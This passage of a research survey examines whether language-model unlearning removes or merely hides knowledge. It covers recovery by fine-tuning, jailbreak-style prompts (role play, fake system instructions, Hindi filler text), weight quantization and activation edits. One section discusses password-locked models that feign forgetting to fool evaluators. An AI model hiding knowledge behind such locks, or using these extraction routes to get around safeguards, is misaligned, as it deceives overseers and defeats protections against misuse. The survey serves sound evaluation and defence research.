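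So it does matter that the removed directions are the dominant ones, but the effect is modest. The change did very little for ordinary RMU. It lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after the attack only from 54.6% to 53.9%, in a model that had scored 57.6% before unlearning. The best results came from combining the change with another technique, which filters dominant directions out of the gradients. When Xiao and colleagues did not treat the average activation as one of the directions to remove, the change made the biology result worse, with accuracy after the attack at 35.4% compared with 29.7% without the change.

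This account may be compatible with the one about syntax. Yoon and colleagues found that questions in the same format as the forgotten ones produced activations and gradients much closer to theirs than other questions about the same authors did. If the dominant directions represent common sentence patterns, among other things, both groups could be describing the same weakness, one in the text and the other in the activations, though neither tested this.

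*Sharp minima.* Chongyu Fan and colleagues had proposed another explanation in 2025. Unlearning looks for weights at which its loss is low. If the loss rises steeply in every direction from that point, the minimum is sharp, and a few steps of fine-tuning are enough to leave it. On a broad, flat minimum the same steps would change little. Their remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains against the worst case within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

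$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \delta).$$

Here $L$ is the unlearning loss, and $\delta$ is a small shift in the weights that represents any change an attacker's fine-tuning might make.

Sharpness-aware minimisation is attractive because it makes no assumption about which text the attacker will use, but the results have been uneven. Xiao and colleagues added it to several unlearning methods and found that it reduced recovery slightly in some cases and not in others, and often lowered the model's general performance. They were promoting a rival method, which may have affected the comparison. The technique could also fall short even if sharpness does explain the recovery, because a few rounds of fine-tuning can move the weights further than the small distance $\rho$ that the training covers.

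## Telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge

Fine-tuning can restore knowledge that a model still holds, but it can also teach the model something new. A higher score after fine-tuning is evidence of recovery only if the fine-tuning text could not have taught the answers.

An evaluator who has a retrained baseline can fine-tune it in the same way as the unlearned model and see how much it improves. When Chen and colleagues did this on TOFU, the baseline improved far less than the RMU model, so new learning probably explains only a small part of the RMU model's improvement. But evaluators of large language models rarely have such a baseline.

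Keeping the answers out of the fine-tuning text is not always enough either. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* using Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on questions about other invented authors. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it could not have known anything about these people. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the dataset. For example, the model may have learned what a correct answer tends to look like. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

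### Fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposes a test that needs no retrained baseline. The test uses independent facts, meaning that someone who knew all but one of them, and everything else in the training data, still could not guess the last one. The evaluator splits the facts at random into two sets, T and V, and applies the unlearning method to both. The evaluator then fine-tunes the unlearned model on T, a procedure called retraining on T, and measures its accuracy on V. Because T gives no clue to the answers in V, a large rise in accuracy on V must come from information that was still in the weights. The test measures what the weights hold, so it doesn't have to resemble a real attack.

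Training on T can bring back the facts in V if the unlearning method mainly trained the model to suppress facts of this kind. Fine-tuning on T weakens that suppression, and the facts in V become accessible again because the model was suppressing them in the same way.

Deeb and Roger also define what it would mean to remove a fact. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948. If unlearning has really removed this fact, then the weights would have come out the same had the answer been 1949, apart from the chance variation in any training run. In symbols,

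$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, and $U$ the unlearning procedure. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out. General knowledge is enough to rule out the year 1200 for the World Health Organization, but not to choose between 1948 and 1949.

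Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large network, so accuracy on V serves as an estimate. The best unlearning method, $U^*$, is then the one that leaves the least for the strongest attack to find:

$$U^* = \arg\min_{U} \max_{\text{Attack}} \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\left(\text{Attack}_T\left(U_{T \cup V}(\theta)\right)\right)\right]$$

The average is over different ways of splitting the facts.

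Suppose a model has learned the years of 500 historical events. An evaluator puts 400 of them in T and 100 in V, and writes a four-option question about each. The original model gets 80 of the 100 V questions right, and still gets 80 right after further training on T. Unlearning all 500 facts lowers its score to 30, and retraining on T raises it to 72. A separate model that never learned any of the events scores 26 after the same training on T, close to the 25 expected from guessing. Training on T therefore teaches almost nothing about V, so the unlearned model must have kept most of what it seemed to have lost. If the evaluator had fine-tuned on all 500 facts, both models could have scored close to 100, and the evaluator could not have told recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge.

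### What the test found

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, using four sets of facts.

| Dataset | An example fact | How the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 | Original training |
| MMLU, with T and V from different subject areas | The moving-coil circuit of a dynamometer wattmeter should have a high resistance | Original training |
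| WMDP-Deduped | The "seccomp" mode in Linux restricts which system calls a process can make | Original training |
| Random Birthdays | Aidan Li was born in 1965 | Fine-tuning before the experiment |

Many WMDP questions overlap. For example, two are about the purpose of the same program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, so training on one would have revealed the answer to the other. Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, which left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions.

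They tested three unlearning methods: gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set; RMU; and random incorrect answer, which trains the model on statements that give the wrong options as fact. In the main comparison, they set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, since a model should lose a fact in every format. T contained 628 questions and V contained 157. They tried six learning rates and reported the best result.

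For the three datasets that the model had learned in its original training, Deeb and Roger report recovery rates above 88% with every method. They define this rate as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T}}.$$

In their abstract, they call this 88% of the "pre-unlearning accuracy", but the original model in the denominator also received the extra training on T. Like other ratios to the original accuracy, the recovery rate is higher than the recovery fraction. In the invented example, the rate is 72/80, or 90%, and the fraction is 42/50, or 84%. Even the model that never learned the events would have a recovery rate of 26/80, or about 33%.

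Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the Years facts so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining on T still restored high accuracy on V. They also tested the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues had made themselves, and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

These results depend on the facts being independent, which is hard to check for real facts. The best check would use a model that was never trained on them, but such a model is hard to find when the events appear all over the web. Feng and colleagues showed that training on some questions can improve guesses on others, so the 88% may be somewhat too high. But better guessing is unlikely to explain a return to nearly the original score, especially for the exact years of unrelated events.

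Estimates of how much an attacker could do with recovered knowledge depend on the format of the test. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models and tested them on the WMDP biology questions. When they scored the letter (A, B, C or D) to which the model gave the highest probability, accuracy tended to return to its original level. When they instead compared the probabilities that the model gave to the full text of each answer, accuracy did not return to that level, particularly after NPO. A high multiple-choice score therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can state the fact on its own. It is still evidence that the information was not removed, because a model without it could not consistently pick the right letter for facts that can't be guessed.

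The test is also of little use for measuring abilities. Deeb and Roger point out that a skill such as programming does not divide into independent facts, so training on part of it would teach the rest. For hazardous capabilities, their method can therefore test whether a model retains particular facts, but not whether it could work out a dangerous procedure from harmless procedures.

### The error in the birthday data

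The first version of the paper reported the same failure on all four datasets. Roger repeated this in an accompanying post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, writing that no method came close to halving the accuracy on V after retraining. But some of the randomly generated names in the birthday data appeared more than once, with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger found the mistake after a reviewer for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, asked about duplicate names. They replaced the duplicates with new names and birthdays and reran the experiments.

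On the repaired data, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answer, but it was still high for RMU, where retraining recovered most of the knowledge. For comparison, Deeb and Roger gave the same training on T to a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best score on V was 31.2%. Guessing gives 25% on average, and the best of several attempts will usually be somewhat higher. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% is close to the untaught model's score, so retraining recovered little or nothing after the first two methods.

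Another experiment in the paper suggests that retraining on T can work on random birthdays, even though they have nothing in common except their form. Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze those layers and ran gradient difference on the second half alone, so the birthdays had to remain in the first half. The retain set was other people's birthdays, so the model could not just stop answering questions about birthdays in general. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35% on the forget set and left it at 82% on the retain set. Retraining on T quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%.

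The procedure can therefore recover random birthdays when the weights still hold them. This makes it more likely that the two unlearning methods, gradient difference and random incorrect answer, removed most of the birthdays in the main experiment. It does not prove this, because Deeb and Roger built the second model specially, and a method might hide facts in a different way that retraining does not undo.

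The correction matters for more than one dataset because many benchmarks rely on facts added by fine-tuning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that most studies of unlearning in language models use this procedure, and TOFU's invented authors are the best-known case. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, a method could erase the facts about TOFU's authors and still fail on knowledge from the original training, which is what developers usually want to remove. They recommend testing on that kind of knowledge instead.

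If facts from fine-tuning are easier to erase, this weakens the evidence from successes on TOFU more than the evidence from failures, because a method that fails there has failed an easy test. The book titles that Hu and colleagues recovered on TOFU therefore remain good evidence of suppression. The high recovery of birthdays after RMU also shows that facts taught by fine-tuning are not necessarily easy to erase.

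The birthday result has a rival explanation. An invented person's birth year is unrelated to anything else the model has learned, so the model has to memorise each one separately. Isolated facts like these may be easier to erase than facts tied to many others. On this view, the birthdays were easy to erase because they were random, and learning them in fine-tuning made no difference.

If isolation were the main reason, the Years facts should also have been easier to erase than general knowledge or biology, because it is hard to work out the exact year of an event from other facts. Yet retraining recovered more than 88% on Years. This counts against the rival explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the King of Spain appears in many contexts in a model's training data, whereas Aidan Li appears only in a list of birthdays. A clearer test would be to mix invented birthdays into a model's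 original training data and then try to unlearn them. Deeb and Roger used only one dataset of fine-tuned facts and left the question to later work.

### Image classifiers with a true baseline

Researchers can avoid these difficulties by using models small enough to retrain. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues trained image classifiers with about 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They then tried to make the classifiers unlearn 500 of the 5,000 airplane pictures. They also trained a model from scratch without those 500 pictures.

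The airplanes chosen for unlearning look unlike most others. A classifier trained on many ordinary airplanes will recognise another whether or not that picture was in its training data, so unlearning the picture makes no visible difference. The retrained baseline classified the atypical pictures correctly slightly less than half the time.

Several unlearning methods brought accuracy on the forget set down to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. For some methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. These methods included SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from its original ones, and random relabelling, which trains the model on random labels for those pictures. The retrained baseline stayed at about 50% after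 the same fine-tuning.

The rise from 50% to nearly 100% must come from traces of the forgotten pictures in the unlearned weights, rather than from learning more about airplanes. Training on the 4,500 airplane pictures in the retain set might well help a model recognise unusual ones, but the baseline trained on the same pictures and did not improve.

Siddiqui and colleagues turn the comparison into a general requirement. Let $M_U$ be the unlearned model, $M_{RS}$ the model retrained from scratch, $D$ the attacker's data, and $A'$ the fine-tuning procedure. An ideal method satisfies

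$$\text{Acc}_F\left(A'(M_U, D)\right) \le \text{Acc}_F\left(A'(M_{RS}, D)\right),$$

where $\text{Acc}_F$ is accuracy on forgotten examples that are not in $D$. The unlearned model may improve as much as the baseline does, since that part is ordinary learning. Any improvement beyond it counts as a failure to remove the data's influence.

When Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned the models on new pictures of the same kind instead of the retain set, the models recovered somewhat less. Fine-tuning on pictures from the original training data apparently did more to restore what the models had learned alongside them.

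Recovery varied by method. One method keeps training on the retain set while shrinking the weights a little at each step. After 100 passes, the model scored 42% on the forgotten pictures, and fine-tuning on the retain set raised the score only to 66%. After 10 passes, the model had hardly forgotten anything, scoring 94.5% before fine-tuning and 99.3% after. Siddiqui and colleagues saw a link between resistance to recovery and how far the weights had moved, and they based a defence on it.

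The effect was also smaller on Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs. SCRUB's accuracy on the forget set rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the retrained baseline's fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. SCRUB had removed less, so there was less to recover, but the unlearned model still ended up about 30 percentage points above the baseline.

A common privacy test, the membership inference attack, failed to detect the problem. The attack uses a model's behaviour on an example to predict whether the model was trained on it. A simple version was right 51.6% of the time on the SCRUB model and 52.2% on the retrained baseline, where chance is 50%. By this measure, SCRUB had erased the pictures as thoroughly as retraining had, yet fine-tuning brought nearly all of them back. A more sophisticated attack might have detected a difference.

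These experiments show that fine-tuning can revive forgotten data without teaching it again. They do not show how often this happens in language models, which are far larger and can infer things that no single training example contains. Siddiqui and colleagues chose classifiers partly because it is often unclear which training examples taught a language model a piece of knowledge, or whether the model could have inferred it from the retained data.

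### Whether a clean deletion could refill itself

In the discussion of Roger's post, one reader wondered whether retraining might be too harsh a test. Suppose someone could remove all knowledge of Harry Potter from a model and nothing else. The model might still have everything it had connected with the novels, and those connections could indicate what was missing. A small amount of fine-tuning on related text could then be enough for the model to reconstruct the rest, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the method had only hidden the knowledge.

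Someone replying in the same discussion questioned whether such a gap would be safe. If fine-tuning can easily turn it back into knowledge of the novels, an attacker might be able to do the same. They gave the example of a developer who replaces every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite. An attacker who noticed the pattern could reverse the answers and recover all the facts.

Deeb and Roger's definition of removal makes this reply more precise. If the weights would be different had the World Health Organization been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, they still contain information about the year, even if only in the trace the deletion left. If the weights would be the same either way, training on other facts can't make the model prefer 1948. So if independent facts have been fully removed, training on T should not restore them. The results on the repaired birthdays fit this, since two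 methods lowered accuracy and retraining on other birthdays did not bring it back.

The image experiments provide further evidence. In the main experiment, all the forgotten pictures were airplanes, so the model might have been able to relearn their shared label from a gap that only marked them as special. But Siddiqui and colleagues also unlearned 500 atypical pictures from all ten classes. After fine-tuning, many of the methods again recovered to nearly 100% accuracy, while the baseline's accuracy remained very low. A gap that only marked these pictures as forgotten would not be enough to recover their labels, because the pictures belonged to different classes.

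The objection is stronger when the facts depend on one another. For example, a model that relearns some of a novel's characters and plot may be able to infer the rest. The objection also applies to tests that count how many steps a model needs to relearn the forget set itself. An unlearned model might learn the material faster than the retrained baseline because it has kept useful surrounding concepts, even if it has lost the specific facts. Fast relearning is therefore weaker evidence of suppression than high accuracy on independent facts that the fine-tuning text never mentions.

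### Knowledge behind a password

The same discussion also raised the opposite worry, that a model could pass the test while still holding the knowledge. A developer might train a model to behave as if it had forgotten something unless the prompt contained a secret password. If fine-tuning on T did not remove the need for the password, the model would still do badly on V, and an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

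The trick would work only if the password lock survived fine-tuning. With existing methods, training a model to answer the T questions usually makes it answer the V questions too, and a simple lock would probably fail in the same way. The comment in the discussion therefore presents the password as a future problem, which would arise if someone developed a method that reliably resists fine-tuning. Such a method would make it harder both for attackers to recover knowledge and for evaluators to find out whether the knowledge was there.

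Deeb and Roger acknowledge a related weakness that requires no password. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering the facts in T would not help recover those in V. High accuracy on V is therefore much more informative than low accuracy. If the facts are independent, high accuracy shows that the weights still held them, while low accuracy could mean that they are gone, that they are well hidden, or that the evaluator chose a poor learning rate.

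How much the password case matters depends on what the developer has promised. An attacker who downloads the model but doesn't know the password and can't break the lock gets nothing, which may be enough for a safeguard against misuse. But if a person has asked a company to erase their data, locking it would leave the company with both the data and the means to retrieve it.

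## Recovery without fine-tuning: prompts, compression and internal edits

Many attackers can't fine-tune the model, because they can reach it only through a chat window. Unlearning would still be useful against them if it hid knowledge without removing it. Researchers have tested this by rewording questions and wrapping them in misleading instructions. They have also recovered knowledge from downloaded models without training, by rounding the weights to lower precision or changing the activations while the model runs. The prompt results matter most for the dispute over threat models, since anyone who can use a model can prompt it.

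### Prompts about invented authors

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, attacked four unlearning methods with prompts alone. The methods were NPO, RMU and two variants of NPO. SimNPO simplifies NPO's loss, and AltPO also rewards the model for plausible alternative answers. The researchers trained Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model on all 200 TOFU authors, then used each method to unlearn two of them, which gave 40 questions to test. The team, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, released the paper in August 2026 and summarised it that November in a Microsoft research blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*.

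A second language model wrote the attacking prompts in eight styles. Some used role play, some claimed authority or imitated system instructions, and others posed the question as a hypothetical or a text to complete. When a prompt failed, the second model revised it and tried again. A third model, the judge, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. Gupta and colleagues counted any score above 0.2 as a success. The table gives success rates in per cent, next to TOFU's forget quality, where 1 is the best possible score.

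| Method | Forget quality | Average success | Least successful style | Most successful style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 47.5 | 87.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 70.0 | 95.0 |

The same attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on the model before unlearning. By this measure, RMU provided almost no protection, and the other three methods provided not much more.

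Some of the leaks are beyond doubt. The AltPO model correctly identified one author as a winner of the Prix Goncourt. The NPO model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how the other author's parents had influenced his style. That sentence was not in the prompt and nobody could have guessed it, so the model must still have stored it.

The overall rates are less certain. Gupta and colleagues compared them with the rate for a model that had learned the facts, but not with the rate for one that never had. The second rate would probably be well above zero, because some of the answers are easy to guess. For instance, their main example of a leak is the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which is Kuwait City.

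The judge also made mistakes. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand without seeing the scores, and agreed with the judge's verdict on seven. In one of the other three, the model said that Al-Kuwaiti's father was an architect and his mother a journalist. They were a florist and a game developer, yet the reply scored 0.739. It had the same sentence structure as the correct answer, which may have raised its score. Gupta and colleagues note that the judge's scores correlate strongly with ROUGE-L (0.92), but ROUGE-L also rewards shared wording, so the correlation is weak reassurance.

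The 84.3% figure for RMU looks the least reliable. Three of the ten replies came from the RMU model, and none was a clear leak. Two described a novelist the model was meant to forget as an author of programming books, and the judge counted one of these as a success. The third was a general answer that the human checker rated as a partial leak. Three replies are too few to estimate a corrected rate, but they suggest that the true rate is lower.

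Gupta and colleagues present their results as a gap between ordinary and adversarial questions, but the models may have leaked on ordinary questions as well. The plainest of their eight styles, which does little more than ask for a full factual answer, succeeded between 77.5% and 82.5% of the time. Forget quality would not reveal such leakage, because it isn't computed from the text the model writes, and with only 40 questions its statistical test can easily miss a real difference.

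Plain questions in seven other languages produced far fewer leaks, 33 in 1,116 attempts. Gupta and colleagues measured these leaks differently, by counting replies with a ROUGE-L score above 0.3, and a correct reply in Arabic or Hindi would share few words with an English reference answer. The low count therefore does not show that translation is harmless. The rates for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese were zero, and German had the highest, 10% for every method.

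The attack had an advantage that a real attacker would lack, because Gupta and colleagues had trained the judge on TOFU. Its scores therefore reflected the correct answers, and those scores determined which prompts to revise. Unlearned models often produce false answers, and someone who doesn't already know the correct one can't easily tell which replies are true.

### Prompts about hazardous knowledge

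Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) got more mixed results in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They tested eight unlearning methods on the WMDP biology questions, using models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. Their attacker sees the model's replies and its raw scores for possible next tokens, and knows which topic the developer wanted to remove. They gave the model solved examples, translated the questions, rewrote them as conversations or poems, replaced the technical terms, or put irrelevant text in front.

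Only one method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), clearly leaked. It had lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B from 66.5% to about 30%. When Jang and colleagues put Hindi filler text before each question, accuracy rose to 57.3%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. The filler had nothing to do with biology, so it could not have supplied the answers. Jang and colleagues don't know why it worked, but they suggest that the way the model splits Hindi into tokens might disrupt the suppression.

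The other seven methods held, but some of them at a price.

| Result under prompt attacks | Methods |
|---|---|
| Accuracy recovered | ELM |
| Held, with general ability close to the original model's | RMU, PullBack & proJect, representation rerouting |
| Held, with lower general ability | TAR, gradient difference, representation noising, RMU with latent adversarial training |

A method in the last row may have resisted the prompts partly because it damaged the model. A model that is worse at answering questions in general will also be worse at answering hazardous ones, however an attacker phrases them.

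RMU's score fell partly because the model often failed to produce an answer at all. Only 40% of its replies were one of the letters A to D, and Jang and colleagues gave the rest the score for guessing, 25%. Accuracy among the properly formatted replies was about 40%, so the model may have retained more knowledge than its score reflected. But when Jang and colleagues ignored the replies and took the letter with the highest raw score, accuracy was similar. The questions that still drew a proper reply may also have been easier than the others.

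They also trained linear probes, small classifiers that try to predict the correct answer from a model's activations. The probes found nothing useful in the RMU model, as Li and colleagues had also reported when they introduced the method. On the ELM model, the probes became accurate once the Hindi filler preceded the question. Given the ELM result, the probes' failure on RMU may not mean that the knowledge is gone. A probe reads only the activations that a particular prompt produces. If the unlearning method has garbled those activations, the probe can fail even though the knowledge is still in the weights.

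*Suppression is not Deletion* applied a similar range of tests, from direct prompts to probes at every layer, to code models that had unlearned outdated programming interfaces. Linear probes could still distinguish the outdated interfaces from the current ones. This is evidence that some trace remains, but telling two interfaces apart requires less knowledge than writing correct code for either.

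RMU resisted the reworded prompts in the study by Jang and colleagues but had the highest leak rate in the one by Gupta and colleagues. The two studies were designed very differently. Jang and colleagues used a fixed list of rewordings, asked multiple-choice questions and tested knowledge from the model's original training. Gupta and colleagues kept revising their prompts, asked for written answers and tested facts they had recently taught the model. The judge's errors probably account for some of the difference in results. The strength of the unlearning could account for more, since RMU had a clearly lower forget quality than the other three methods on TOFU.

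When a prompt recovers a fact, the model may not have kept that exact fact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that models can infer a seemingly forgotten fact from related facts they still know, even ones they hold with low confidence. Feng and colleagues add that prompt attacks often give the model new information, such as solved examples, which makes it hard to tell what the model knew before. Inference is as bad as recall if the developer promised that users could not get the information, but if the promise was to remove a person's records, a correct inference from other people's data may not be a failure.

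### Why prompts can fail where fine-tuning succeeds

In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported tests on a model that had unlearned its forget set by gradient ascent. They tried reworded prompts, jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), examples in the prompt, and compression of the weights to 4 bits. None of these restored more than a trace of the lost knowledge, whereas fine-tuning restored almost all of it.

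This result comes from a single model, but it shows that a model can resist every attack available through a chat window and still retain the knowledge. The prompt studies and the fine-tuning studies agree in some cases and disagree in others, probably because unlearning methods suppress knowledge in different ways.

If the suppression depends on the prompt, so that the model answers badly only when it detects a hazardous question, an attacker can try to rephrase the question to avoid detection. The Hindi filler may have worked on ELM in this way. Gradient ascent can instead damage the model's ability to produce an answer however the question is phrased. Rewording will not help then, but fine-tuning can still repair the damage, as it did in Yoon and colleagues' experiments on TOFU.

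The strength of the unlearning also matters. A developer who wants to preserve a model's general ability will change its weights only a little, and a lightly unlearned model is likely to leak under both kinds of attack. The models that Gupta and colleagues attacked had kept most of their general usefulness. After heavier unlearning, prompts may stop working before fine-tuning does.

A successful prompt attack is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning would also succeed, provided the model did not get the answer from the prompt or by inference. A failed attack is only weak evidence that fine-tuning would fail. It may be weak evidence even about other prompts, because most tests use a fixed list. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* observes that current benchmarks, including TOFU and WMDP, do not adapt their prompts to the unlearning method.

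Earlier tests had found that jailbreaks did not work on unlearned models. Łucki and colleagues, whose fine-tuning attack needed only ten examples, adapted an automatic jailbreak to the unlearning methods they were attacking and recovered a good part of the hazardous knowledge. The result was text that an attacker could place before a question in an ordinary prompt. However, finding that text required the model's weights, because the search computes how each change to the text would affect the network. If the model runs only on a company's servers, an attacker would have to find the text on a similar model and hope that it also works on the company's.

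### Compression

Language models usually store each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantization rounds the weights to a coarser scale so that the model takes up less memory, and people who run open-weight models on their own computers do this routinely. A simple version rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

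where $N$ is the number of bits and the maximum is over a group of weights that share a scale.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this rounding can undo unlearning. With unlearning methods that include a term to preserve the model's general ability, models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and had 83% of it after rounding to 4 bits. That is a recovery fraction of about 78%, without any further training or added information.

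This happens because unlearning often changes each weight by less than the rounding step. In a hypothetical group of weights whose largest value is 0.08, the step at 4 bits is 0.01. If unlearning changes one weight from 0.0312 to 0.0309, both values round to 0.03, and the change disappears. At 8 bits the step is 0.000625, so the original weight rounds to 0.03125 and the unlearned one to 0.030625, which preserves the change.

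For weights scattered evenly between the multiples of $\Delta$, a shift of size $\delta$ smaller than the step changes the rounded value with probability

$$P(\text{change}) = \frac{|\delta|}{\Delta}.$$

In the example, this is 3% at 4 bits and 48% at 8 bits. At 4 bits, most of the compressed weights are therefore identical to those of the compressed original model. The few that change move by a full rounding step, which adds noise, so the compressed model does not return exactly to the original. The formula also agrees with Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues' finding that rounding to 8 bits brought back little of the unlearned knowledge.

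Developers keep the changes small to preserve the model's general ability. A low learning rate and a penalty for losing that ability both keep the unlearned weights close to the original ones, so rounding can undo the changes. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues propose a larger learning rate, applied only to the parts of the network most involved in the forgotten material, so that the changes are big enough to survive rounding.

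Compression does not always restore unlearned knowledge. In a later test by Xu and colleagues, rounding the weights of a gradient-ascent model to 4 bits restored almost nothing. This is expected if unlearning had moved many of the weights by more than the rounding step. Fine-tuning the model still recovered nearly all of the knowledge, so resistance to compression mainly shows that the weight changes were large.

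Compression also differs from the other routes because it needs no attacker. A company might unlearn a model, test it at full precision, and then compress it to reduce the cost of serving it. If compression brought the knowledge back, ordinary users would encounter it without trying. The company can prevent this by testing the compressed model before release. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because whoever downloads the model decides how to compress it.

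### Edits inside the network

People who have a model's weights can also change its activations while it runs. This requires as much access as fine-tuning on one's own machine, and more understanding of the model. It is mainly useful for testing whether unlearning removed knowledge or only suppressed it, because if the model recalls facts after an edit that contains none of them, the edit can't have supplied them.

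Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai applied this idea to RMU in a 2024 post, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. They found that when an RMU model reads a hazardous prompt, it adds a large component in one particular direction to its activations, and this disrupts the later layers. They removed the component. If $h$ is the activation and $\mathbf{r}$ a vector of length one in the disruptive direction, the corrected activation is

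$$h' = h - (h \cdot \mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{r}.$$

This changes only the component of $h$ along $\mathbf{r}$. The model regained much, but not all, of its lost accuracy on WMDP.

The recovery shows that RMU's training does not fully reach its target. If the activation on hazardous text had exactly matched the meaningless target vector in the loss function, subtracting that direction would have left zero, and the later layers would have had no information to use. The useful information must have remained alongside the noise. Łucki and colleagues later used a similar technique and recovered most of the hazardous knowledge from the RMU version of Zephyr-7B.

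Arditi and Chughtai studied one method. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap extended the question to many public models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an Anthropic Fellows Program study published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog on 23 November 2026. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it.

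According to the news site Infobae, Shone and Dunlap tested 23 unlearned models on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. On the standard test, which scores the letter the model chooses, accuracy had fallen towards chance while general performance held up. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

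The standard test can therefore miss knowledge because of its answer format. Feng and colleagues had found the opposite difference in their fine-tuned models, which showed more recovery by letter than by full text. An evaluator who uses either format alone may underestimate how much knowledge a model holds.

The ranking alone does not prove that the model retained the knowledge. A model might rank the correct text above the alternatives because it sounds more plausible, and questions where this happens would be overrepresented among those the original model got right. Testing a model trained without the cybersecurity material would show how much of the effect comes from plausibility. Shone and Dunlap's stronger evidence comes from individual neurons.

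In their account, each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers (the parts of the network that process each token separately) has one fixed vector. When the neuron fires, it adds this vector, multiplied by the strength of its activation, to the running total that the model passes from layer to layer. For input $x$, a layer with $n$ such neurons contributes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(x)\,\mathbf{v}_i,$$

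where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ its vector. This makes it possible to compare every neuron in an unlearned model with the same neuron in the original and see which ones changed what the model computes.

They found two mechanisms. The first is injected noise. Infobae reports that in the models that did best on the standard test, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than they did before unlearning, but remain weak on other text. Their vectors then dominate the running total, and the model can no longer work out the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular kind of input, such as a secret phrase. Here the trigger is text about cybersecurity. The mechanism closely resembles what Arditi and Chughtai had seen in RMU.

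The second mechanism is late suppression, which they found after gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR. These models appear to compute the correct answer in their middle layers and then suppress it near the end. The damage also affects text unrelated to cybersecurity. This could help explain why no prompt worked on Xu and colleagues' gradient-ascent model, because suppression that affects all kinds of text leaves an attacker no trigger to avoid. Noise triggered only by a particular topic should be more vulnerable to a well-chosen prompt, although none of the rewordings that Jang and colleagues tried on RMU worked.

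Shone and Dunlap tested the role of the altered neurons by restoring them. In some of the models, restoring a small group brought back the lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, puts the size of the small group at a few dozen out of about 460,000 neurons and describes the recovery as partial.

Restoring the neurons probably switched off the noise and let the rest of the network work as before. The neurons could instead have contained the missing facts themselves, so that restoring them put the knowledge back. That is less likely, because a few dozen neurons probably could not store the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions. Shone and Dunlap also argue, in the study's companion post, that models spread each fact over many neurons.

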